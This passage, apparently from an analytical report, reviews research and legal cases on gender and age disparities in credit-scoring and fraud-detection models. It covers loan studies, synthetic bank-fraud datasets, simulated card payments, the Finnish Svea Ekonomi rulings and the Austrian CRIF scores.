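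Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, studied the effect of gender under three kinds of law. They used a large public dataset of consumer loans from the lender Home Credit to simulate the models a lender could build under each. Singapore allows lenders to use gender in a model, Canada and the EU allow them to collect it but not use it in a model, and the United States generally prohibits both.

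Ovchinnikov reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* that withholding gender made discrimination nearly 2.8 times as large and reduced profits by about 0.25%. The researchers measured discrimination by comparing the shares of accepted women and accepted men who repay, known as positive predictive values. If accepted women repay more often than accepted men, the lender may have set a stricter standard for women.

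This measure has the same weakness as a comparison of default rates, because the shares can differ even when a lender makes no errors. The increase is more informative than the level, because the researchers applied different rules to the same data. But a gap that grew by a factor of 2.8 could still be small, and the ratio does not measure how many reliable women the model rejected.

The researchers also tried to reduce the gap without giving the model an applicant's recorded gender. They balanced the training data by adding women or removing men, which reduced discrimination but lowered profits, because some riskier men also got loans. Another approach was to train a model to predict gender in a country where lenders can record it, then use its predictions where they cannot. The predictions were up to 91% accurate, and using them reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profits by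 0.15%. An American lender that did this would probably still be considering sex in its decisions, which Regulation B forbids. According to Smith School of Business' *AI Bias When Antidiscrimination Laws Turn Sour*, the researchers would at least let lenders collect gender data to test their models, provided that lenders are accountable for how they use it.

### Separate models for women and men

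Separate models for women and men can account for facts about borrowers that predict default differently by gender. Andreeva and Matuszyk found several in the car loans. Being single rather than married multiplied the odds of default by 5.4 for men but only 2.3 for women. Having three or more children rather than none tripled the odds for women but had no clear effect for men.

Separate models for women and men raised women's AUC from 0.794 to 0.806 and left men's almost unchanged. When the researchers combined both groups' predictions, the improvement in the test data was small enough to be due to chance. The men's model resembled the model for all borrowers, which is unsurprising because nearly three-quarters of the borrowers were men.

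A larger test comes from Mexico, where the law lets lenders use gender. Since 2021, Mexican rules have reduced the reserves that banks must hold against many loans to women, because international evidence suggests that women default less. For *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (2024), Chioda, Gertler and colleagues worked with RappiCard, a card issuer part-owned by the delivery app Rappi. None of the applicants had an ordinary credit score, so the researchers used delivery orders, phone type and other data to predict who would fall more than 60 days behind on payments. Their sample of 123,042 cardholders was 38% women, and the average age was 25.

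The researchers compared a pooled model, trained on women and men together, with separate models for each gender. The pooled model, which received gender as an input, ranked women slightly less accurately (AUC 0.744) than men (0.757), even though the women had placed slightly more orders with the app. The separate models did not narrow this gap, with AUCs of 0.740 for women and 0.755 for men.

Separate models did increase women's approvals. The researchers assumed that the lender would accept anyone with a predicted risk of 20% or less.

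| Decision | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Both models approve | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Only the separate model approves | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Only the pooled model approves | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Both models refuse | 40.2% | 42.6% |

With separate models for women and men instead of a pooled model, women's approval rate rose by 3.5 percentage points and men's fell by 0.2. Chioda and colleagues conclude that separate models identify low-risk women whom the pooled model would refuse, and that this makes lending fairer without meaningfully reducing accuracy.

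Their figures support the increase in approvals better than the claim that the additional women are low-risk. The default rate among approved customers rose from 9.8% to 10.2%. If 10,000 people with the sample's mix of women and men applied, these rounded figures imply about 120 more approvals and 30 to 40 more defaults. That is a far higher default rate than among the other approved customers, so many of the additional loans probably went to people close to the 20% limit. Together with the slightly lower AUC for women, this suggests that the separate models approved more women without better predicting which of them would repay.

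### Supermarket purchases and the ranking of women

New kinds of data could improve predictions for women whose credit files contain little information. Lee and Yang (2024), in *Properties of Alternative Data for Fairer Credit Risk Predictions*, tested this with records from a credit card issuer and a supermarket chain that belong to the same company, which operates in several countries in Asia and Africa. Only 14% of the 30,005 cardholders in the sample were women. Unlike in the European and American samples, women defaulted more often than men (9.7% versus 8.0%).

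The researchers first trained a group-blind model on ordinary credit scores, income, work and number of dependents. Its AUC was 0.675 for men and 0.660 for women. They then added spending on each of 410 supermarket product categories, one at a time, and retrained the model 1,500 times per category with different random samples. About half the categories narrowed the gap, a quarter widened it and the rest had no significant effect. Three categories, including bar soap, reversed the gap, so that the model ranked women more accurately than men.

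Lee and Yang attribute these differences to two properties of the data. A product category can be a stronger sign of default for one gender than for the other. For example, if buying cigarettes were associated with default among women but almost all the men bought them, cigarette purchases would help the model rank women but be of little use for ranking men. A category can also reveal gender, so a group-blind model can weigh the same behavior differently for women and men. The gap changed most when a category had both properties.

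A good proxy for gender can help women or hurt them. Spending on feminine hygiene products and spending on canned meat predicted gender about equally well, but the hygiene products widened the accuracy gap between women and men, while the canned meat narrowed it. A rule that banned all strong proxies for gender would remove some data that make predictions for women more accurate.

A more accurate model does not necessarily narrow the accuracy gap between women and men. Only 56% of the categories improved the model's overall accuracy, and the gap narrowed in about half of those cases. When a category improved accuracy for women, the gap narrowed 84% of the time.

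These results are specific to one group of customers. The original gap of 0.0156 is also uncertain because only about 400 women in the sample defaulted, which makes the standard error of the women's AUC alone about as large as the gap. Repeating the analysis 1,500 times reduces the effect of how the researchers split the sample but adds no new women. The researchers warn that their significance tests can mislead for this reason.

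### Gender, age and family status together

In *Fair Models in Credit*, Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023) tested combinations of gender, age, marital status, single parenthood and number of children to look for gaps that separate checks by age and gender can miss. They used 129,457 loans of up to €700 that an online lender made in Spain between 2013 and 2019. The model did not receive any of the tested attributes.

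Their main measure was the average odds difference, which is the gap in approval rates between two groups, calculated separately for people who repaid and people who did not, then averaged. A negative number means that, on average, the model approves a smaller share of the first group than of the second, after accounting for whether people repaid.

| Groups compared | Average odds difference, in percentage points |
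|---|---|
| Under 25 and older, all borrowers | +0.6 |
| Under 25 and older, without children | +2.3 |
| Under 25 and older, with one or two children | −12.1 |
| Under 25 and older, married | −15.1 |
| Women and men, all borrowers | +0.9 |
| Women and men, under 25 | −0.5 |
| Women and men, with three or more children | −4.2 |

The model treated young people overall much like older people, but it was considerably stricter with young parents and young married people. Among borrowers under 25, it was 12.1 points stricter with single parents than with others. Being a young woman made almost no difference.

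Kim and colleagues describe the large gaps as evidence of higher error rates. But a model that is stricter with a group usually makes more wrong refusals and misses fewer defaults, so total errors need not rise. The average odds difference can also miss a real accuracy gap. In the invented example of 1,000 applicants, the model made more errors of both kinds about the young, yet the average odds difference is only −2.5 points because the model approved fewer of their reliable payers but more of their defaulters.

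Different repayment rates probably explain part of the pattern, since they can make wrong refusal rates unequal even in a well-calibrated model. Among borrowers under 25, about 64% repaid overall, but only 52% of those who were married and 52% of those with one or two children did. The study therefore identifies young parents as a group that may often be wrongly refused, but it does not show that the model overstated their risk.

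With only application and credit-bureau data, the model was about 6.5 points more lenient with women than with men, and 3.1 points stricter with people under 25 than with older people. Adding bank transactions and information about the applicant's device brought both differences close to zero, even though the model never received the applicant's gender or age.

### Why results differ between lenders

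One reason for the mixed results is that women are not the safer borrowers everywhere.

| Study | Loans | Women who defaulted | Men who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreeva and Matuszyk | Car loans in an EU country | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* | US personal loans | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Spanish microloans | 35% | 36% |
| Lee and Yang | Credit cards, country undisclosed | 9.7% | 8.0% |

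A model that omits gender overstates women's risk only if women default less often than men with the same recorded facts, and understates it if they default more often. In Lee and Yang's sample, women also had lower incomes and slightly lower credit scores. These differences may explain some or all of their higher default rate, so the table alone does not show the direction of any calibration error.

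Borrowers also differ by type of loan. A car loan in a man's name may pay for a couple's only car, while a €700 online loan often goes to someone banks would refuse. Definitions of default differ too. The car lender counted two missed payments in a row, and the Mexican researchers counted debts more than 60 days overdue. If women are more likely than men to catch up after missing a payment, the first definition would make them look riskier than a definition based on longer delays.

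Ranking accuracy need not follow the same pattern as default rates. Lee and Yang cite a study from a middle-income South American country in which rankings based on credit-bureau data were slightly more accurate for women (AUC 0.600) than for men (0.580). In the car loan, Mexican card and supermarket studies, the AUC was lower for women than for men. Such differences can depend on how much borrowing women have done, which facts the lender records and how many women it has already accepted.

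Finally, the studies used different measures, and the same model can look fair by one and biased by another.

### What approved loans cannot show

All these comparisons use only approved loans, so they are open to the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described. If past lenders demanded more of women than of men, women could look safer in the loan records than they are among applicants, and a group-aware model could understate the risk of future female applicants.

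This problem affects the American platform less, because software made every decision from facts that the researchers could also use. The researchers could therefore compare women and men about whom the platform had similar information. However, borrowers still chose whether to accept an offer, and the data contain no repayments from people the platform refused.

The limits are clearer in the car loan study. Andreeva and Matuszyk simulated refusing 60% of unmarried customers, but the bank had already approved all of them, and very few borrowers in the data defaulted. The researchers argue that their results should still hold for the kind of applicant the bank accepts. But the simulation cannot show what would happen to the women the bank turned away, who might have gained the most from a more accurate model.

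In Mexico, Chioda and colleagues had applications from 686,277 people but repayment records for only 136,062 cards. The lender had chosen those customers with simple rules, which the researchers think may have reduced the differences between women and men in the data. The lender plans to give cards to a random sample of the people its new model would refuse. It could then count how many reliable women and men the model would have turned down.

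## Studies of fraud checks on new accounts and payments

Fraud checks can turn people away before they borrow anything, so loan records contain little information about these checks, and researchers use separate fraud datasets. They have compared error rates by age in checks on new bank accounts, mostly with data from one European bank. They have also compared women and men in simulated data on card payments.

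### How a fraud check differs from a credit decision

Fraud checks are used to detect impostors rather than to predict repayment, as credit models do. In account-opening fraud, someone applies with a stolen or invented identity, then quickly uses up the account's credit line or receives illegal payments through the account. The bank bears the loss because it cannot trace the fraudster.

The age on a fraudulent application belongs to the false identity. If a model misses a fraud in an older person's name, no older applicant benefits, and the real owner of the name may suffer. Wrong refusals harm honest people whose true age is on the form.

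Banks often limit wrong refusals to 5% of legitimate applicants, because people they reject may take their business elsewhere. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) trained a model that caught 57.9% of fraud within that limit. In the earlier example of 10,000 applications, such a model would stop 58 of the 100 frauds and refuse 495 honest people, so about nine in ten of the people it refused would be honest.

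The model reached the 5% limit by refusing anyone with a predicted fraud risk above 5.1%. That cutoff minimizes the bank's costs if one missed fraud costs as much as about 19 wrong refusals (94.9 divided by 5.1). Customers may lose much more from a wrong refusal than the bank loses in business. EU law treats access to a basic bank account as a right, and a block on an existing account can cut people off from their money. *Accounts Often Frozen for Weeks on Fraud False Positives, Says CFPB* (Grant, 2024) reports that many American banks did not tell customers about a freeze or explain how to lift it. *Locked out* (Lipson) reports that Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service received at least 1,389 complaints about closed current accounts in 2022–23 and upheld a quarter. Neither source gives an error rate.

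### Wrong refusals by age at a European bank

Much of the research on account opening comes from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Its researchers obtained more than 500,000 online applications that a large European bank received over eight months. They usually trained models on the first six months and tested them on the last two, because a bank must also detect new fraud with a model built on old cases.

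*Turning the Tables* splits applicants at age 50. About 2% of the applications in the names of the older group were fraudulent, compared with 1% for the younger group. The paper suggests that fraudsters prefer to impersonate older people because banks give older people larger credit lines. If so, honest older applicants look riskier because fraudsters choose identities like theirs.

Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, used the real applications to study what happens when a bank retrains a model on its own decisions. A bank that blocks an application never learns whether it was fraudulent, but commonly records it as fraud anyway. In the example of 10,000 applications, the bank would eventually discover the 42 frauds it missed and would then have 595 applications labeled as fraud, 495 of them from honest people.

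These labels also make the bank's error rate look lower than it is. The bank would count 9,405 honest applicants, not 9,900, because it had mislabeled the other 495. Suppose its next model refuses 5% of the 9,405, or about 470 people, and all 495 mislabeled applicants. The bank's records would show that it wrongly refused 5% of honest applicants, but the true figure would be 9.7%.

The researchers simulated four rounds of retraining, one month apart. The true rate of wrong refusals for older applicants rose from 8% to 30%, while the bank would have believed its overall rate was still 5%. The paper gives 15% for younger applicants in both the first and last rounds, although it states that the rates tripled. A starting rate of about 5% would fit that statement and the overall limit, so the first-round figure is probably a misprint.

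The experiment assumes that nobody corrects the labels of blocked applicants. A bank that investigated some of these applicants could slow the rise. Setting a separate cutoff for each age group made the recorded rates equal, but the true rates still tended to move apart because the bank would choose the cutoffs using the same faulty labels. Discarding old training data brought the recorded rates closer to the true ones but widened the age gap.

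### The Bank Account Fraud datasets

Banks rarely publish applications, so *Turning the Tables* introduced a synthetic dataset of them called Bank Account Fraud. The researchers kept 30 facts about each application, such as whether the phone number was valid and how many applications came from the same postal area. They then added random noise to the records and grouped ages and incomes into bands to protect applicants' privacy.

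The researchers then trained 70 versions of a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces artificial records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They selected the version whose records were most useful for training and testing fraud models, and removed any record that exactly matched a real one. This produced a base dataset and five variants, each with one million applications. The data include age, income and employment status, but not gender.

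The variants change the size of the age groups, their fraud rates, or how easily a model can separate fraudulent from legitimate applications.

| Dataset | Older applicants | Fraud rate, younger | Fraud rate, older | Ease of detecting fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23% | 0.9% | 1.8% | As generated |
| Variant I | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | As generated |
| Variant II | 50% | 0.4% | 1.9% | As generated |
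| Variant III | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Easier for the younger group |
| Variant IV | 50% | 0.3%, then 1.5% | 1.7%, then 1.5% | As generated |
| Variant V | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Easier for the younger group at first, then equal |

In variants IV and V, the change comes after six months, so the pattern a model learns no longer holds when the researchers test the model.

The researchers trained 100 versions of LightGBM, a gradient-boosted tree model, on each dataset. To compare the two age groups, they divided the lower wrong refusal rate by the higher one, so 1 means equal rates. The most accurate models on the base dataset scored about 0.3, refusing honest older applicants more than three times as often as honest younger ones. At an overall wrong refusal rate of 5%, this would be about 11% of honest older applicants and 3% of honest younger ones. Alves and colleagues found a similar ratio of 0.33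 with their own model.

The higher fraud rate among older applicants explains only part of this gap. Under Chouldechova's formula, twice the fraud rate roughly doubles the wrong refusal rate if the share of refusals that are correct and the missed fraud rate are the same in both groups. The gap here is threefold, so the models must also have been correct less often when they refused older applicants, or have missed less of the fraud in older applicants' names.

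The variants support this conclusion. In variant III, the fraud rates are equal, but the gap was about as large as in the base dataset because fraud was easier to detect in the younger group. In variant II, the older group's fraud rate is almost five times the younger group's, yet the gap hardly changed. In variant I, the fraud rates are equal and the older group is small. Models trained on it were often fairer, but their results varied more.

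The ratio of 0.3 may not apply to the original bank. At the 5% limit, a model trained and tested on the real applications caught 75.4% of fraud, compared with 56.0% for one trained and tested on the synthetic data. A model trained on the real applications caught only 37.2% of fraud in the synthetic ones. The first round of the retraining experiment, which used real applications, also suggests a smaller gap between the age groups, perhaps 8% compared with 5%, though that round had only three months of training data.

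*Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger ratio, using the base dataset without limiting wrong refusals to 5%. It compares the shares of older and younger applicants that each model flagged, correctly or not. A logistic regression was 53 times as likely to flag older applicants as younger ones, and a random forest was 46 times as likely, but both models flagged hardly anyone and caught almost no fraud.

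The figure of 15.7 for a third model, naive Bayes, is more informative. The model's rounded accuracy and detection figures imply that it flagged about two-thirds of older applicants and 4% of younger ones. Only 3.5% of the older applications were fraudulent, so nearly all the flags on older applicants must have been wrong. A bank is unlikely to use such a crude model, but the result shows how much of a small group an untuned model can wrongly flag. Yalcin and colleagues describe the older group as 50 and over, but it probably starts at a higher age, because it makes up only 4.3% of their data, compared with 23% in *Turning the Tables*.

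Human review might reduce the age gap, but the available test cannot show whether it would. Alves and colleagues simulated 50 fraud analysts who reviewed some of the model's riskier cases. With a mixed team, the cost of errors fell by 14% to 19%, while the ratio stayed between 0.29 and 0.37. But the researchers had programmed the standard analysts to be, on average, as unfair to older applicants as the model, and another group to be more unfair. The small change in the age gap therefore partly reflects these assumptions.

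### How the data and the model interact

*Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* investigated the causes of unequal errors by adding two invented groups, A and B, to the real bank applications and controlling how they differed. The study repeated each test with ten random versions of the added data, using six types of model and 50 settings for each type. Because the groups were invented, the results concern causes of unfairness in general and do not measure a gap between real age groups.

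When group membership had no connection with fraud or anything else, the best models treated both groups equally on average, even if one group made up 99% of applicants. But individual results varied widely. In two months of the bank's data, a group with 1% of the applications would have about 1,250 applications, and a model at the 5% limit would wrongly refuse about 62 of the group's honest members. Chance alone could easily move that number to 47 or 77. A bank that tested its model only once could therefore find a gap where there was none, or miss a real one.

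When one group had a higher fraud rate, models wrongly refused more of its honest members but missed less of its fraud. Either withholding the group attribute or balancing the fraud rates in the training data was enough to even out the errors.

Those remedies failed when the fraud rates were equal but fraud was harder to recognize in one group. Models made more errors of both kinds about that group. Balancing the fraud rates could not help because they were already equal, and withholding the attribute widened the gap in wrong refusals. For example, a fake-looking email address may be a strong sign of fraud in an older person's name but a weak one in a younger person's. A model without access to age must give that sign the same weight for everyone.

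The choice of model mattered too, but no type was always the fairest. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were the most even-handed when the groups differed in their fraud rates. They became the most uneven and unpredictable when fraud was harder to recognize in one group. A bank therefore cannot choose a model on the strength of a fairness test on someone else's data. (FairGBM and related methods build fairness into training or model selection.)

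Wrong labels in the training data could harm a group or help it. The researchers relabeled some honest members of group A as fraudsters until the group's apparent fraud rate doubled, and the models then refused more of its honest members. When group A actually had twice the fraud rate, labeling some of its frauds as honest tended to equalize errors between groups.

Fraudsters also change their methods once a model starts to catch them. Pombal and colleagues imitated this by adding two facts that made fraud easy to detect in one invented group during training but were useless in the test months. The best models became less accurate and less fair. They relied so heavily on the two added facts that they failed to learn other useful signs of fraud, and they did worse than models trained without those facts. The models that performed best before the change were no longer the best afterwards, so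 a fairness check at launch can quickly go out of date.

### Women and men in simulated card payments

Fraud checks on card payments run repeatedly for the same customer. Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024) describe *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* as the first published bias audit of such checks. They trained LightGBM models on two simulated datasets that include gender. Sparkov covers 1,000 cardholders and 800 merchants over two years, and IBMCard covers American cardholders over several decades.

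The researchers first applied the same cutoff to women and men, which produced five false alarms for every fraud caught. The models detected about the same share of fraud for both genders, but their false-alarm rates differed.

That difference appeared only when the researchers divided the gap between the two rates by the higher rate. If a model wrongly flags 0.3% of women's payments and 0.2% of men's, the gap is 0.1 percentage points, but women's payments are 50% more likely to trigger a false alarm. Dividing 0.1 by 0.3 gives a relative gap of 0.33. The researchers called any relative gap above 0.05 significant, following a convention from earlier research rather than a statistical test. By that standard, the difference between rates of 0.20% and 0.22% would be significant. The measure also doesn't show whether women or men had the higher rate of false alarms.

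Protection against fraud differed by gender when the researchers set a separate cutoff for each gender and allowed fewer false alarms per fraud caught. With the IBMCard data, it differed even at five false alarms per fraud caught, although there was no such gap with a shared cutoff. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on whether the test used one cutoff or two.

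Removing gender from the models did not reduce the gaps. Kamalaruban and colleagues think other facts in the data probably revealed customers' gender. The Alan Turing Institute's *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025), written with the card network Mastercard, found that customers' age and gender were still closely related to other facts after they were removed. But that work also used synthetic data, and its models predicted spending instead of fraud. Another possibility is that fraud was harder to recognize for one gender. In the account-opening tests, withholding the attribute made matters worse in that situation.

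### Errors per payment and per customer

Even if a fraud model wrongly blocks the same percentage of everyone's legitimate payments, customers who make more payments are more likely to experience a wrong block. If that rate is 0.2% and the errors are independent, someone who makes 100 legitimate payments a year has an 18% chance of at least one wrong block, while someone who makes 500 has a 63% chance. If women used their cards more often than men, a larger share of women would therefore experience a wrong block.

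Errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. If 100 women and 100 men each make 100 legitimate payments, a model might wrongly block one payment for each of 20 women and ten payments for each of two men. Both groups would have a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, but the blocks would affect 20% of the women and 2% of the men. The two men, with a tenth of their payments blocked, may find their cards unreliable.

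The New Zealand Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank fell short in communicating its scam concerns* (2026) describes the case of a customer called Isabel, who had been buying cryptocurrency with money from her bank account since 2023. In July 2025, after a $1,000 purchase, the bank blocked her card and restricted her online banking until she spoke to its staff the next morning. Less than four weeks later, a $2,000 purchase triggered another block.

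Kamalaruban and colleagues propose judging a model on each customer's last 100 payments, for example, and giving more weight to errors with serious consequences, since a declined payment for essential goods usually does more harm than one for a luxury. They did not run such a test, and it would be hard to do with real accounts because several people may share an account and one person may hold several cards.

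### What simulated payments cannot establish

Researchers rely on simulations because payment records are private and commercially valuable. In *CardSim*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Allen (2025) explains that public datasets of real payments tend to be old, small and heavily masked. A popular European dataset from 2013 replaces nearly all the original facts with mathematical combinations of them, so researchers cannot use it to compare customers by age or gender.

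The fraud labels can also be unreliable. In IEEE-CIS, another widely used dataset, once a customer reports fraud, every payment on the account counts as fraudulent until the account closes or 120 days pass. Some of those payments may be legitimate, and a model that wrongly blocked a legitimate one would be scored as having caught fraud.

Simulations avoid the privacy problem, but their designers decide how customers spend and what fraud looks like. One simulator that Allen describes labels every payment above a certain amount as fraud. If its designers also made men spend more per purchase, a model would find more fraud among men, whether or not real men commit more fraud. Allen's own simulator uses American payment surveys to set how often people pay by card and how much they spend, but does not give its cardholders an age or gender.

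The gender gaps that Kamalaruban and colleagues found therefore show that a standard model can produce unequal false alarms, and that ordinary measures can hide them. The study does not establish whether such a gap exists among real cardholders, or how large it is. The researchers regard their findings as robust because they were similar in both datasets. That similarity is reassuring about the method, but both datasets are simulated, and two simulations can give similar results and still differ from real payments.

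Newer research has not filled this gap. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) compares card customers by continent. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) uses the Sparkov and IEEE-CIS datasets to test ways of catching high-value frauds. It warns that models in use can have unequal error rates across customer groups, but does not measure them. There appears to be no public audit of real declined payments that compares error rates by customers' age or gender.

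Outsiders may not be able to establish that a model was responsible for a decision. AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?* describes a bank that denied using artificial intelligence to close accounts. When the journalists presented documents about its automated monitoring, the bank acknowledged that algorithms were involved but said a person always made the final decision.

The closest recent study with real data, *Detecting and mitigating bias according to the European AI Act* (van der Pol, 2026), examined the model a Dutch telecom company uses to predict whether applicants will commit fraud or fail to pay for their subscription. The AI Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category, but the company treats the model as high-risk because it also assesses creditworthiness.

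van der Pol found bias related to several variables and attributed it to the large imbalances in the data. The thesis compares the share of fraud that the model catches in each group and the share of its fraud predictions that are correct. Neither is a wrong refusal rate, which can differ widely between groups even when refusals are about equally likely to be correct.

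## Complaints and rulings about purchase credit and credit cards

When a customer challenges a refusal, a regulator or tribunal can make the lender disclose how it decided. In Finland and Austria, firms that had no financial information about a person scored men lower than women. In the United States, couples complained that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands.

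### A Finnish refusal based on group statistics

In July 2015, the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man who was trying to buy building materials online. He was in his thirties, spoke Finnish and lived in a sparsely populated rural area. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, when he asked why, the company first replied that it did not have to give a reason. It then explained that it had relied on a rating from an outside scoring service, which used statistics and did not consider each applicant's own creditworthiness. The company conceded that this might seem unfair to an applicant.

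The man complained to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year. Svea Ekonomi had checked its own records and a register of payment defaults, and neither showed a default by the man. The company had not asked about his income or looked into his finances. Its decision was therefore based on the outside score, which depended on facts such as his age, gender, mother tongue and place of residence.

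The scoring service calculated how common bad credit records were in each population group and awarded points accordingly. Men got fewer points than women because they defaulted more often, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. The man would have qualified for the credit if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish.

On March 21, 2018, the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the company from continuing the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000. The tribunal found direct multiple discrimination, meaning that the company had treated the man worse because of several protected characteristics at once, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. The ombudsman counted his young age, gender, language and place of residence among them.

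Svea Ekonomi's country manager replied that no outside body should define the company's credit criteria, and that the decision affected every firm that used statistical scoring. The company announced an appeal but never filed one. Equinet reports that the ombudsman believed other lenders used similar scores without assessing whether the individual could pay.

The case is clear evidence of unequal treatment, because a woman with the same record would have got the credit. It also involves a score gap, which the scoring service created deliberately. But it does not establish an accuracy gap, because nobody knows whether the man would have repaid, and the ruling did not depend on how often the score was wrong. The tribunal did object that where a person lives reveals nothing about their ability to repay, even with statistical methods. This is too strong as a general claim, because default rates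 can differ between places. But under the ruling, even a score that predicted every group's default rate exactly could not have been the sole basis for a refusal.

In a later case, a separate authority, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman, examined a complaint about Svea Ekonomi's automated credit decisions and found that the company used a fixed upper age limit. According to *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a notice republished by the EU's board of data protection regulators (EDPB), the system took no account of applicants' finances. The ombudsman decided that age alone does not describe a person's solvency or willingness to pay. He ordered the company to change its assessments and to explain to the complainant how the automated decision worked. The company did not appeal.

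A fixed age limit creates an accuracy gap by definition. Above the limit, the wrong refusal rate is 100%, because the lender rejects everyone who would have repaid. Below the limit, the rate is lower as long as the lender accepts some reliable applicants. The missed default rate above the limit is zero, so no older applicant benefits from being wrongly accepted.

### How a correct group average misjudges individuals

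A lender with no financial information about an applicant may still know how often people of the same age and gender in the same district default. In the earlier formula for noisy credit files, *k* is then 0 and the best estimate is the group average. Even if that average is exactly right, it can be the wrong estimate for every person in the group.

In a hypothetical example, two districts each have 1,000 applicants of the same age and gender. Most applicants have steady incomes and a 3% risk of default. The others have unstable incomes and a 33% risk. A lender that knows nothing about their incomes predicts the same risk for everyone in a district, and refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 5%.

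| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 3% risk | 900 | 950 |
| Applicants with a 33% risk | 100 | 50 |
| Predicted risk for everyone | 6% | 4.5% |
| Decision | Refuse all | Accept all |
| Wrong refusal rate | 100% | 0% |
| Wrong refusal rate if the lender knew incomes | 7% | 4% |

Both predictions are perfectly calibrated, but nobody in district A has a risk of 6%. The true risk is half that for 900 people and more than five times that for the other 100. The lender refuses the 900 safe applicants in district A but accepts 950 equally safe ones in district B, along with 50 people whose risk is 33%.

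If the lender knew applicants' incomes, it would wrongly refuse about 100 people across the two districts instead of 940. It would miss about 11 more defaults, because it would lend to almost twice as many people. Within a district, the score based on group averages cannot rank applicants, so its AUC is 0.5. Across both districts its AUC is 0.54, compared with 0.71 for a score that uses income.

Another weakness of the Finnish score was that it reflected how common bad credit records were in a group, although Svea Ekonomi already knew the man had none. Suppose 10% of men and 6% of women have a default on file, and people with clean files are equally reliable whatever their gender. A man with a clean file would then lose points because of other men's defaults, even though his gender told the lender nothing more about his risk. The loan-record studies suggest that women often default less than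 men with the same recorded facts, but a lender cannot work out how large that difference is from the overall shares of women and men with bad records.

Simply adding points for separate characteristics can also count the same difference twice. If a rural area has a higher default rate only because more men live there, a man in that area would lose points once for his gender and again for his address.

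### Austrian scores by gender, age and address

The privacy campaign group noyb, founded by the activist Max Schrems, says the credit bureau CRIF holds the name, date of birth and address of almost every adult in Austria, and issues scores from 250 to 700. According to noyb, CRIF has no financial information about some 90% of the people in its database and bases their scores on age, gender and address. CRIF's clients include Klarna, which offers purchase credit, and the online shop Zalando, as well as banks, phone companies and energy suppliers.

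In 2025, noyb requested data from the credit bureau CRIF on behalf of 2,440 volunteers. noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025) analyzes more than 28,000 scores that CRIF had sent to companies about them. Klarna appeared to be CRIF's largest customer. CRIF had payment history for only about 10% of people in Austria, and it consisted mostly of debt-collection claims, including some paid long ago.

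| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Women | 547 |
| Men | 522 |
| Vienna | 523 |
| Graz | 519 |
| Linz | 513 |
| Rest of Austria | 530 |

Scores also rose by about 2.6 points per year of age. At that rate, a 60-year-old would score 104 points higher than a 20-year-old, about four times the difference between women and men.

The press release presents age as the characteristic that matters most, but it also quotes Schrems as saying that the score depends mainly on address and that age and gender have only a minor influence. The averages don't show which is right. The three cities are only 7 to 17 points below the rest of the country, but scores also vary considerably within them. According to News.at's *Datenschützer von Noyb klagen Kreditauskunftei CRIF* (2026), Schrems told reporters that one person's score rose by 150 points after a move from Vienna to the province of Carinthia.

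The volunteers are not a random sample of Austrians. All the regional averages are 530 or lower, so if they cover the same scores as the averages for women and men, at least two-thirds of the scores belonged to men. The averages are also not adjusted for age, which could explain the whole gender gap if the women were on average ten years older than the men.

However, CRIF has confirmed that women tend to score higher. Ingrid Francisco, a data protection expert at the company, told reporters that this was because women are statistically better at paying. If gender itself enters the calculation, as noyb says, women and men who are otherwise identical get different scores, which is unequal treatment similar to what the Finnish tribunal prohibited.

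A modest difference in average scores can have a large effect on refusals. Suppose women's scores average 547 and men's average 522, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 60 points, and a shop refuses anyone below 450. It would refuse about 5% of women and 12% of men.

The scores' effect depends on how clients use them. noyb says the score often determines whether someone gets a contract. CRIF denies that the score is decisive and says clients are responsible for interpreting it.

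### Evidence on the accuracy of CRIF's scores

In a letter to clients, CRIF defended its score as scientifically grounded and highly effective in limiting their default risk. It added that neither the data protection authority nor the courts had ever objected to its scoring procedure. The letter gives no AUC, error rates or default rates to support the claim about risk.

Francisco said that people with no negative entries always get a middling positive score, so they can take part in economic life unhindered. She also disputed that the score uses only basic personal details. Other inputs include frequent moves, the number of email addresses and phone numbers, and how long a person has been in the database. These are facts about the individual, but only indirect signs of whether someone will pay.

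At least one complaint is hard to reconcile with the claim that people can take part unhindered. noyb describes an electricity company that refused a contract to a customer with no debts and a well-paid permanent job. The customer had received a score of 446, although CRIF had said several times that it held no data on them.

Schrems also cites the late billionaire Dietrich Mateschitz, whose score was 540. Schrems calls this slightly below average, but it is above the average for the male volunteers. Both examples suggest that the score can fail to reflect obvious facts about someone's finances, though they do not show how often it leads to wrong refusals.

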